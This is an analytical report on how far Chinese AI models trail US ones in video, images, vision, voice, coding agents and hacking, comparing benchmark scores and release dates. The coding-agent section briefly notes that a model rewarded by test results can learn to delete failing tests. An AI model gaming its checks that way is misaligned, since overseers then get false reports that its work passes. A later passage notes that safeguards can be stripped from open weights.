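Votes suit video because there is no answer key for a good clip, and because a developer can't train on the questions as it can with old exam problems. But a voter judges one finished clip from each model, and a single clip can't show several things that matter to professional film and advertisement makers.

The number of attempts it takes to get a usable clip matters. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* describes Chinese creators' complaints that a character's face changes from one shot to the next, product photos come out wrong, and shop signs fill with garbled Chinese characters. Price also matters a great deal if each failed attempt costs money. Artificial Analysis listed Sora 2 Pro at $30 a minute and xAI's Grok Imagine at $4.20, though voters rated Grok Imagine slightly higher. MAGI-2 charges 15 yuan, about $2, for 30 seconds.

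The two sites also disagree, as they did over Wan 2.6 and Sora 2, probably because their prompts and voters differ. Their ratings are relative to the other models listed that week, so a score from June isn't strictly comparable with one from November.

SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark group, scores models on set tasks instead. In its October test of image-to-video models, MiniMax's H3 scored 71.46 points, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash 67.38 and Wan 3.0 66.63, according to 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026). H3's lead came entirely from practical tasks, where it scored 75.82. Wan 3.0 beat it on basic skills, 68.51 to 67.10.

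But SuperCLUE gives zero for any prompt that a model won't carry out. Seedance 2.5 and the Google model both lost points this way because of limits on showing real people, clip length or content. This scoring is a reasonable measure of what a customer can get done, but it is misleading as a comparison of the labs' models. H3 might not keep its four-point lead over Google if the refused prompts were left out.

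### The end of Sora

OpenAI had stopped competing by then. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* that the company shut Sora down in March 2026 because it used too much computing power. A notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) gives the product's last day as 26 April, less than 17 months after its public launch.

Sora 2 was still a strong model when OpenAI withdrew it. Sora 2 Pro ranked seventh on Arena in June, four points behind Veo 3.1. OpenAI dropped Sora along with other projects that needed a lot of servers, and in October The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company intended to bring it back.

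Any lag measured against OpenAI after the spring of 2026 is harder to interpret because OpenAI gave up on Sora 2. Google's and xAI's models are the fairer comparison for Chinese labs.

### Images: from GPT-4o to GPT-Image-2

OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, and it quickly became popular because it followed complicated instructions and spelled words correctly in images. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, better known as Nano Banana, followed in August and was especially good at editing a photo without changing the person in it.

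Three Chinese models came out within weeks of Google's Nano Banana. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen-Image in August, shortly before Nano Banana appeared, and ByteDance released Seedream 4.0 in September. Tencent published the weights of HunyuanImage 3.0 at the end of September, and in early October the model took first place in Arena's text-to-image ranking, ahead of Nano Banana. Judged by Arena's blind votes, Chinese labs therefore matched GPT-4o within about six months and Nano Banana within about one month.

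The gap in image generation reopened in 2026. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports that Google's Nano Banana Pro, built on Gemini 3 Pro, reasons about an image's composition before drawing it and can look up facts with Google's search engine. By mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 led Arena's text-to-image list with 1386 points. Google's Nano Banana 2 Lite was fifth with 1250, according to *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API*.

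The best Chinese model on the list at the start of August was ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro, which had risen five places to sixth, according to IT之家. In the last week of November it was ByteDance's newer Seedream 5.5, which IT之家 put eleventh with 1296 points. Ratings drift over five months, so the comparison is rough, but 1296 against GPT-Image-2's 1386 would mean that voters choose GPT-Image-2 about 63% of the time.

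Part of the reason may be that the best image generators now rely on a language model to plan the picture. If so, Chinese labs have to close some of the gap in general language models before they can close this one, and in 2025 none did. OpenAI kept image generation when it shut Sora down.

### Why Chinese labs caught up so fast in video

Published methods best explain how quickly Chinese labs first responded to Sora. The diffusion transformer had been published 14 months before OpenAI showed Sora, Chinese researchers had developed their own version, and OpenAI's report outlined its method. If published methods were enough, competent teams outside China should also have been able to build similar models. Some did, including the American start-up Luma AI, which opened its Dream Machine to the public within a week of Kling's debut.

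Many people credit Chinese labs' progress in video generation to the huge libraries of short clips that Kuaishou and ByteDance own. Kuaishou had over 600 million active users when it launched Kling. The data surely help, but they can't be necessary, since Shengshu, MiniMax and Sand.ai have all built strong models without running such a platform. The advantage also isn't unique to China, since Google owns YouTube.

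Video models have also been small. HunyuanVideo has about 13 billion parameters and the larger version of Wan 2.1 about 14 billion, while DeepSeek's V3 language model has 671 billion, so a company short of advanced chips could still train a video model. I find this explanation persuasive for 2024 and 2025 but less so for later models, since Sand.ai went from 114 billion parameters in August 2026 to 480 billion in November. Running the models is expensive in any case, and that expense ended Sora.

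Product focus explains the negative lag. OpenAI held Sora back for 298 days after showing it, and later decided that its chips were worth more elsewhere. Sacra's investor note *Sora lost to Google and ByteDance* argues that coding and business customers bring OpenAI more revenue per chip. Kuaishou had the opposite incentive because its advertisers were a ready market for generated video. By late 2024 they were spending more than 30 million yuan a day on AI-generated marketing material, according to Sacra's *Kling Becomes Commerce Video Infrastructure*. In November 2026 Kling raised 19.8 billion yuan from outside investors at a valuation of about $18 billion, more than Kuaishou's own market value.

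## Image understanding and live voice after GPT-4V and GPT-4o

GPT-4V is the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, and GPT-4o is the model behind ChatGPT's natural-sounding voice mode. OpenAI demonstrated both abilities months before most people could use them, so the lag is four to six months longer if measured from the demonstrations than from wide availability. Chinese developers quickly released similar products but took longer to match the quality. For voice, most of the evidence that they have matched it comes from the developers themselves.

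### How a language model reads a picture

OpenAI showed GPT-4 answering questions about images on 14 March 2023, the day it released the text version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), it had finished training the model in 2022. It then spent months testing the model with developers and with Be My Eyes, a service for blind people whose test group grew from about 200 to 16,000, before the general release on 25 September. Alibaba published its own image-reading model, Qwen-VL, on 25 August (Fortune, 2023), 164 days after OpenAI's demonstration and 31 days before OpenAI's general release.

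Developers usually enable a language model to read images by attaching a second network, called a vision encoder. *Qwen-VL* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes how Alibaba did this.

1. The software resizes the picture to 448 × 448 pixels and cuts it into squares 14 pixels wide, which makes 32 × 32 = 1,024 squares.
2. The vision encoder, which has 1.9 billion parameters, turns each square into a list of numbers.
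3. A small adapter compresses the 1,024 lists to 256, using attention with 256 learned queries.
4. The language model reads the 256 lists as if they were tokens of text, together with the user's question, and writes an answer.

Alibaba had a head start because it already had its own language model, Qwen-7B, and took the image encoder from OpenCLIP, a public project that had rebuilt an image model OpenAI described in 2021. It first froze the language model and trained only the encoder and adapter, on 1.4 billion captioned images. It then trained all the parts together on tasks such as reading documents and charts.

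OpenAI described GPT-4V's training in a few sentences. The model learned to predict the next word from text and images, and OpenAI then tuned it on human preferences, as it had done for GPT-4. OpenAI did not explain how images enter the model.

### Documents after four months, exam questions after a year

MMMU is a set of college-level questions that come with a diagram, chart or photo. *MMMU* (Yue et al., 2024) reports a score of 56% for GPT-4V, which agrees with the 56.8% that Chinese developers quote. The scores below for Chinese models are the developers' own, and those for Qwen-VL-Max come from a copy of Alibaba's project page on Ecosyste.ms.

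| Test | GPT-4V (Sep 2023) | Qwen-VL (Aug 2023) | Qwen-VL-Max (Jan 2024) | InternVL 1.5 (Apr 2024) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Qwen2-VL-72B (Sep 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college questions) | 56.8 | – | 51.4 | 45.2 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 88.4 | 65.1 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 92.8 | 96.5 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 78.5 | 65.7 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 85.7 | 88.3 |
| MathVista (visual math) | 49.9 | – | 51.0 | 53.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |

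Qwen-VL came out before GPT-4V but was much worse at reading documents. Alibaba released the closed Qwen-VL-Max on 18 January 2024, 115 days after GPT-4V. It beat GPT-4V on documents, charts and visual math but was five points behind on MMMU.

InternVL 1.5 is an open-weight model from Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners. In *How Far Are We to GPT-4V?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) attributed earlier open models' trouble reading text in images partly to low resolution. Qwen-VL uses 256 tokens for every picture, even a page of small print. InternVL 1.5 instead cuts the picture into tiles of 448 × 448 pixels and uses 256 tokens for each. It enlarges an 800 × 1300 image to 896 × 1344, which makes six tiles, and adds a thumbnail of the whole picture, for a total of 7 × 256 = 1,792 tokens. Chen and colleagues also got a little help from GPT-4V, the model they were trying to match, by fine-tuning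 InternVL 1.5 on image descriptions that GPT-4V had written.

MMMU includes questions on subjects such as organic chemistry, so scores depend more on the language model's subject knowledge than on image resolution. InternVL's language model had only 20 billion parameters. Alibaba built Qwen2-VL-72B by attaching a vision encoder to a 72-billion-parameter language model, and *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reported a score of 64.5% on MMMU.

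Qwen dates the release of those weights to 19 September 2024, which is 360 days after GPT-4V's release and 18 months after its demonstration. Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternVL2, from July 2024, may have passed GPT-4V slightly sooner. On a strict count, Alibaba's text model Qwen2.5-72B also took 18 months to pass GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two lags should match if the language model was what held Chinese vision models back.

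### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1

Qwen2-VL-72B read documents better than GPT-4o, released 129 days earlier, but was almost five points behind on MMMU and further behind on a harder version of the test. Alibaba's next model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, came out in late January 2025, about eight months after GPT-4o. *Alibaba's Answer to DeepSeek* reports that it beat GPT-4o on questions about videos, 73.3% to 71.9%.

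AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists GPT-5 at 84.2% on MMMU in August 2025 and GPT-5.1 at 85.4% that November. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro also scored 85.4% on 14 February 2026, 191 days after GPT-5 and 93 days after GPT-5.1. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus reached 86% around the start of April. These lags are uncertain because the developers reported all of the scores themselves, and the part of MMMU they usually report has 900 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of about two points.

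An independent test was less favorable to Chinese models. *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues) ranked models on picture questions in Chinese, where Chinese labs ought to have an advantage. GPT-5 with extended thinking got 91% right and GPT-4.1 got 90%. The best Chinese model, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro with thinking, got 85%, one point more than GPT-4o.

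In September 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, which takes in text, images, sound and video. The model beat Claude Opus 4.6 on visual math (91.8% to 65.5%) and on questions about everyday photos (87.7% to 73.9%), according to Qwen Team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026). But Opus 4.6 was seven months old by then, and Alibaba's vision comparison included no OpenAI or Google models. The lag behind the best US vision models at the end of 2026 is therefore unclear.

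### Three voice models in a chain, or one

ChatGPT could hold a spoken conversation before GPT-4o. One model transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and another model read it aloud. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) reports average delays of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. Because GPT-4 received only a transcript and produced only text, it couldn't pick up the speaker's tone or background noise, and it couldn't laugh or sing.

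On 13 May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a single network trained on text, images and audio together. It responded to speech in 320 milliseconds on average and 232 at best, about as fast as a person. Text and image input were available that day, and paying ChatGPT subscribers generally got the new voice mode in September.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes GPT-4o as an "autoregressive omni model", which produces its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. But OpenAI did not publish the model's size, its architecture or how it turns sound into tokens. *Mini-Omni2* (2024), an early attempt to build an open equivalent, notes that the technical specifications were still undisclosed in October 2024.

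### Chinese voice models since August 2024

| Model | Developer | Date | Who could use it | Months after GPT-4o's demonstration | Months after its voice rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Omni | Tsinghua University and a start-up | Aug 2024 | Anyone (weights) | 3 | −1 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Z.ai | Oct 2024 | Anyone (weights) | 5 | 1 |
| Doubao real-time voice | ByteDance | Jan 2025 | App users | 8 | 4 |
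| Qwen2.5-Omni | Alibaba | Mar 2025 | Anyone (weights) | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Alibaba | Sep 2025 | Anyone (weights), API customers | 16 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | Alibaba | By Apr 2026 | API customers | 23 | 19 |

*Mini-Omni* (2024) was a small research model that could take in speech and speak its answers without a separate text-to-speech program. It showed that researchers outside OpenAI could copy the basic idea within three months, before most ChatGPT users had tried the original. It didn't come close to GPT-4o's general ability. GLM-4-Voice was the first model of this kind from a major Chinese lab, and ByteDance was the first to put one into a mass-market app. Claims that either was as good as GPT-4o come from the developers themselves.

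The Qwen Omni models are better documented. Alibaba splits the work between two networks, which it calls the Thinker and the Talker. The Thinker processes the audio directly and generates a text reply. The Talker receives that text along with some of the Thinker's internal representations, which let it adjust its tone. It then produces sound tokens that a small decoder turns into a waveform. In Qwen3.5-Omni, a second of audio takes 6.25 tokens, so ten hours take 225,000 and fit into the model's 256,000-token window.

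Qwen2.5-Omni had the right structure but was too slow for conversation. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) measured a delay of about 13 seconds before the first sound, more than twice that of the GPT-4 voice pipeline OpenAI had replaced. The Talker, the part of the model that generates speech, needed two seconds to produce one second of audio. Alibaba redesigned the Talker for Qwen3-Omni, and the tutorial lists delays of 449 and 702 milliseconds for Alibaba's cloud version.

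If response speed is the only test, Qwen3-Omni is the first Chinese model with outside evidence of matching GPT-4o's live voice. It came 16 months after OpenAI demonstrated the feature and a year after the rollout. Doubao very likely matched GPT-4o's speed sooner, since ByteDance built it for live calls.

### What the response times leave out

Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) reports a delay of 235 milliseconds for the smaller version and 435 for the larger. Alibaba calls these figures theoretical, and they assume one user at a time. With eight simultaneous users, the delays rise to 352 and 955 milliseconds.

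Users also wait while the software detects whether they have finished speaking. *People Making Conversation* (2026), a test of how naturally voice models converse, lists the default wait in OpenAI's interface as half a second of silence. A model that takes 320 milliseconds to respond would then start speaking about 0.8 seconds after the user stops.

The newest voice models are slower because they can reason before speaking. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* gives a time to first audio of 1.12 seconds for GPT-Realtime-2 (May 2026) at its lowest reasoning setting. Alibaba reports about one second for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. By late 2026, the two countries' models had become about equally fast.

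### Who has tested the voices

Alibaba's benchmarks mostly measure listening. Qwen3.5-Omni transcribes accented Mandarin with an error rate of 3.5%, against 23.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also beats Gemini 93.1 to 88.9 on VoiceBench, which tests replies to spoken questions, but loses on some other dialogue tests. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash trails Gemini 3.8 Flash by about two points or less on three tests of spoken interaction.

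All the audio scores for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash come from written answers, so they don't show whether its voice sounds natural or whether it interrupts people. Alibaba also left OpenAI's voice models out of that comparison. The evidence for a match therefore applies only to Google and comes from Alibaba's own tests, though it's reasonably strong for understanding speech.

Independent tests exist, but the Chinese models they include are poor stand-ins for the best Chinese voice models. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) gives voice and text models the same problems to measure how much worse models reason when they have to speak. It compares Qwen2.5-Omni, which has 7 billion parameters, with text models as strong as GPT-5. *From Text to Voice* (2026) tests whether models can operate software from spoken requests. It covers three OpenAI voice models and the open-weight Qwen3-Omni, which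 has only 3 billion parameters active at a time.

Testers can download those models, but ByteDance has not released Doubao's weights, and Alibaba offered Qwen3.5-Omni only through its API, according to The Decoder. An independent test comparing Doubao with ChatGPT's voice mode would be better evidence of the lag than any of Alibaba's tables.

OpenAI set a new target on 8 July 2026 when it released GPT-Live, which listens and speaks at the same time and passes harder questions to a reasoning model in the background, as *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* describes. Uberti and Malkani, who worked on it at OpenAI, write that this removes the separate program that had to guess when the user had finished speaking. ByteDance has a model of the same type, SeedRealtime, which *OmniVChat* (2026) cited in September. ByteDance was therefore less than three months behind on this feature and may have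 been first, but outsiders have yet to measure how well SeedRealtime converses.

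## Coding agents and tool use after Claude

A coding agent is a model that edits files, runs commands and corrects its own mistakes until it finishes a software task. Anthropic's Claude models led this field from 2024, and Cloutier and colleagues credit coding and similar agent work with lifting Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. Chinese labs took seven to 11 months to match Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 models on independent tests, and less time on the developers' own scores. In July 2026, a Chinese model ranked first in one kind of coding, building web pages.

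### A loop of model, tools and test results

A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program, called a scaffold or harness, that connects the model to a computer. The two work in a loop.

1. The harness gives the model the task and a list of tools, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command.
2. The model reasons about what to do next and asks for one of the tools.
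3. The harness runs the tool and adds the result, perhaps an error message, to the model's context.
4. The loop repeats until the model submits its work or runs out of tokens.

A long loop gives the model many chances to go wrong. Kimi K3 averaged 83 steps per task on one set of office tasks. If each step goes right 99% of the time and no mistake can be undone, a model finishes 0.99^83 = 43% of tasks that long. At 98% per step, it finishes only 19%. Real agents do better than this because they run tests, notice failures and fix them, so learning to recover from mistakes matters about as much as making fewer of them.

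Labs train coding agents with the kind of reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. Each training problem comes with a sandbox, a sealed-off computer that holds some code and a set of tests. The model takes as many steps as it needs in the sandbox, and its reward depends on the test results. Building thousands of sandboxes with reliable tests is a large engineering job. The tests also have to be hard to cheat, because a model that earns a reward by deleting a failing test will learn to delete tests. DeepSeek had done little of this work for R1, so Chinese labs had more catching up to do in software than in mathematics.

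### What SWE-bench Verified measures

The standard test of coding agents is SWE-bench Verified, a set of about 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, including Django and matplotlib. The agent gets a user's complaint and a copy of the project as it was before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the complaint. The evaluator then runs tests to check whether the change worked and whether everything else still works.

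Because the problems come from real code, their solutions are already public. A model may have seen the corrected code in training, and CAISI cites SWE-bench Verified as a test where agents can also look it up. Scores also depend on the harness and the token budget. CAISI says its own scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', so a developer's score for one model can't be compared with CAISI's score for another.

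### The steps from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024 and an updated version, much better at coding, on 22 October. The October version could also operate a computer by looking at screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. On 24 February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code, a harness that developers run inside their own projects. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 followed on 22 May.

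Three Chinese labs released coding models with public weights that July, Moonshot with Kimi K2 on the 11th, Alibaba with Qwen3-Coder on the 22nd and Z.ai with GLM-4.5 on the 28th. Their developers' published SWE-bench Verified scores put all three between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4. By that measure, Kimi K2 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet 137 days after its release. Alibaba also released its own command-line harness with Qwen3-Coder, 148 days after Claude Code came out.

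CAISI's scores are less favorable to the Chinese labs. They are easier to compare because CAISI tested every model itself, although its setup may have changed between 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Country | Released | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 20 Jan 2025 | 25% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | US | 22 May 2025 | 67% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | China | 28 May 2025 | 45% | – |
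| GPT-5 | US | 7 Aug 2025 | 63% | – |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | Aug 2025 | 55% | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 6 Nov 2025 | 56% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 5 Feb 2026 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | US | 7 Apr 2026, selected users | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | US | 23 Apr 2026 | 81% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 24 Apr 2026 | 74% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 28 May 2026 | 87% | 61% |
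| GLM-5.2 | China | 16 June 2026 | 75% | 42% |

R1 could barely work as an agent in January 2025, and DeepSeek more than doubled R1's score in seven months. Even so, when CAISI tested V3.1 in September 2025, DeepSeek trailed the best US models most in software engineering and hacking. V4 Pro, which came 337 days after Claude Opus 4, is the first Chinese model in the table to pass it.

That is an upper limit, because the table leaves out several strong Chinese coding models from the winter. One was Z.ai's GLM-5, which was released on 11 February 2026, 265 days after Claude 4, and beat it on the developers' own scores. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* also reports a considerably higher score for that model than the 56% CAISI measured.

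### Unseen work on PortBench

PortBench, CAISI's private test, is harder to prepare for. The model has to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and CAISI scores it by the share of hidden test cases the new version passes. The model can't reuse a fix it has seen before, and it has to reproduce every behavior of the original that the tests might cover.

On SWE-bench Verified, V4 Pro was five points behind Opus 4.6 and seven behind GPT-5.5. On PortBench it was 16 points behind Opus 4.6 and 34 behind GPT-5.5, which had come out the day before.

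The pattern repeated with GLM-5.2. Z.ai described the model as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put the lag at a matter of weeks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees that it was probably the best open-weight coding model at its release but puts it 19 points behind Opus 4.8 on PortBench. Each score has a margin of error of four or five points, so that gap is real, but the two-point difference between GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro could be chance. In Conffab's *Towards Long-Horizon Tasks*, a Z.ai speaker had called the earlier GLM-5.1 "on par" with Opus 4.6 in coding, but 131 days after Opus 4.6 came out, GLM-5.2 was still well behind it on PortBench.

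I think training on the public test only partly explains why Chinese labs' models do worse on the private one. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench in CAISI's tests, almost exactly the same as V4 Pro. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by eight points on SWE-bench Verified but by less than one on PortBench. SWE-bench Verified mostly calls for small repairs, which many models can now make. PortBench requires rewriting a whole program, and that separates the strongest models from the rest, whatever country they come from.

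Private company code is harder still. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on ten tasks, such as getting billing right or calculating taxes, from codebases the company licensed from real businesses. The best combination, Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, solved 38.8%. Ten tasks are too few for a precise ranking, but the score suggests that a model that solves 90% of SWE-bench Verified may still fail at a lot of real work.

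### METR's time horizons

METR, a research group that tests how well AI agents work on their own, measures progress in hours instead of percentages. It pays skilled professionals to do its software, machine learning and hacking tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for a task, and p(t) is the chance that the agent completes it. At t = h this chance is 50%, and METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon. The exponent β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish much faster than people.

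In preliminary tests of six DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the frontier models of late 2024. That is a lag of seven months from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The newest Chinese model on METR's list of time horizons, which runs to May 2026, is Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. METR estimated its horizon at 58 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out 255 days earlier. GPT-5, released three months before K2 Thinking, had a horizon of 2 hours 18 minutes on the same scale. Claude Opus 4.5, released later that November, reached 4 hours 49 minutes.

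K2 Thinking's horizon at 80% reliability was only 12 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.88. With that value, the formula gives K2 Thinking a 32% chance of completing a task that takes a person 2 hours 18 minutes, compared with 50% for GPT-5. METR ran K2 Thinking through an outside hosting company, so a hosting fault could have lowered the estimate.

The ratio between two time horizons can mislead, because the same proportional increase is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. K2 Thinking's horizon was already past 30 minutes, so the gap between it and GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 reflects a real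 difference in ability.

The table collects the lags for Anthropic's main steps, with the test behind each match.

| US model | Released | Chinese match | Released | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | 22 Oct 2024 | DeepSeek's mid-2025 models | From 28 May 2025 | METR's tasks | About 7 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | Kimi K2 | 11 July 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, developers' scores | 137 days |
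| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | METR's time horizon | 255 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 Apr 2026 | SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's scores | At most 337 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | None up to GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | PortBench | More than 131 days |

No independent test shows when a Chinese model first matched the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model that matched the October version must also have caught up with the June one, so the lag behind the June version was at most 342 days.

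METR's method measures the models of 2026 imprecisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has too few tasks that long, and it treats any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) described METR's evidence that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If a Chinese model reached Opus 4.6's level, METR's original tasks could show that it was close but not whether it had caught up.

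### Kimi K3 at the top of two rankings

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 only for hacking skills, so it has no PortBench score from them. The outside evidence on its other agent work comes mainly from Arena and Artificial Analysis, and is much better than the evidence for V4 Pro or GLM-5.2.

In Arena's front-end ranking, voters choose between two web pages or apps. K3 scored 1,679, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618. According to The Decoder, it was the first Chinese model to lead the ranking. By Arena's formula, voters would choose K3 over Fable 5 about 57% of the time. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only 37 days earlier.

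Artificial Analysis tests office work with AA-Briefcase. The model gets a large collection of files and has to produce something a manager might ask for, such as a spreadsheet, a presentation or a mock-up of an app. All of the tasks are private. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives these results:

| | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 1,543 | 1,574 | 1,501 | 1,347 |
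| Requirements met | 51% | 56% | 42% | – |
| Presentation rating | 1,471 | – | 1,660 | 1,492 |

If the ratings use the usual scale, K3's work would beat Fable 5's about 46% of the time and Opus 4.8's about 76%. Moonshot's previous flagship, K2.6, scored only 816. K3 could not have trained on these private tasks, so its second place is strong evidence that its skill carries over to unfamiliar work.

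K3 averaged 56 minutes and $10.57 per task to achieve that result. It cost about ten times as much as K2.6 and more than Opus 4.8, and it took about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. On these tasks, K3 offered better results than Opus 4.8 at a higher price, the reverse of the usual tradeoff with Chinese models.

Moonshot's own tests gave mostly similar results. 老编聊科技 (2026), in *Kimi K3实测*, lists K3 at 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, half a point behind GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, both at 84.6. On SWE Marathon, a test of long coding jobs, K3 scored 42.0, Opus 4.8 40.0 and Fable 5 35.0. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes a less standard trial that gave each model up to 24 hours to speed up four pieces of graphics-chip code. Moonshot found K3 competitive with Fable 5 and well ahead of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of the four tasks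 covered attention mechanisms from K3's design, so the trial suited K3. Moonshot still ranked K3 behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

### Why one model can lead one test and trail on another

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest case of a Chinese model leading US models on one agent benchmark while trailing them on another. In Moonshot's October comparison, it scored 51.7 on SWE-Marathon, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (46.3) and GPT-6 Astra (42.5). On Terminal-Bench Science, which sets scientific computing tasks, it scored 38.1, while Opus 5.5 scored 63.3 and Astra 68.1. Franzen cautions that Moonshot combined its own results with published ones from different harnesses, but that can't explain the gap of 25 to 30 points on Terminal-Bench Science.

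Training explains much of it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says that the extra training that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro was reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work. Moonshot released the two models 99 days apart, and Artificial Analysis tested both:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 13% | 67% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% |
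| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |
| CritPt (research physics) | 23% | 25% |

Extra training raised the command-line score fivefold but barely changed the three scores that depend on scientific knowledge or expert reasoning. It put K3.1 Pro ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and roughly level with Opus 5.5, both of which were less than two months old. A model gets better at the kinds of work its sandboxes contain, and a lab can build a sandbox for any task whose result a program can check, but it can't teach a model scientific knowledge in the same way.

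A lead on command-line tests can also disappear quickly when the test gets harder. K3 almost topped Terminal-Bench 2.1 in July but scored only 13% on version 4.0. The American models that scored around 60% on version 4.0 came out after K3, so the gap doesn't show that K3 was behind its contemporaries. But a score of 88% on a test that several models have nearly mastered is a poor guide to how any of them will do on the next one.

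Arena and PortBench also judge work differently. Voters in Arena's front-end ranking compare finished pages and choose the one that looks and works better. K3 is trained for that kind of work, since it checks screenshots of its pages and revises them. Voters won't notice a bug that appears only when a customer enters a foreign address, but PortBench's hidden test cases are meant to find such bugs. A model with good visual taste and average thoroughness could therefore top Arena's ranking and do badly on PortBench. Nobody will know whether K3 fits that description until CAISI or someone else runs it on a test like PortBench.

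The harness can also change how models rank, so Brand and Lambert's objection to CAISI's simple tools and fixed token budgets applies here too. Z.ai's speaker recommended Claude Code as the harness for GLM and said nearly all Chinese labs use it, so Chinese models may perform best in an American company's product. They may also have learned from Claude's outputs, as Anthropic alleges. Token budgets, such as PortBench's million tokens per task, matter most for models that take more steps. K3 averaged 83 steps per AA-Briefcase task and Fable 5 averaged 67, so a strict limit would cut K3 off more often, even on tasks it would eventually have finished.

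## Cyber capabilities, as measured by government institutes

Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, have measured how far Chinese models trail in hacking skills. Most of the evidence on the overall lag comes from developers, ranking sites and research groups.

Government institutes have a practical reason to measure how far open models trail closed ones. A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse and ban users, but nobody can recall published weights, and anyone who runs them can remove the safeguards. The time between the release of a strong closed model and an equally strong open one is therefore roughly the time defenders have to prepare.

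### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

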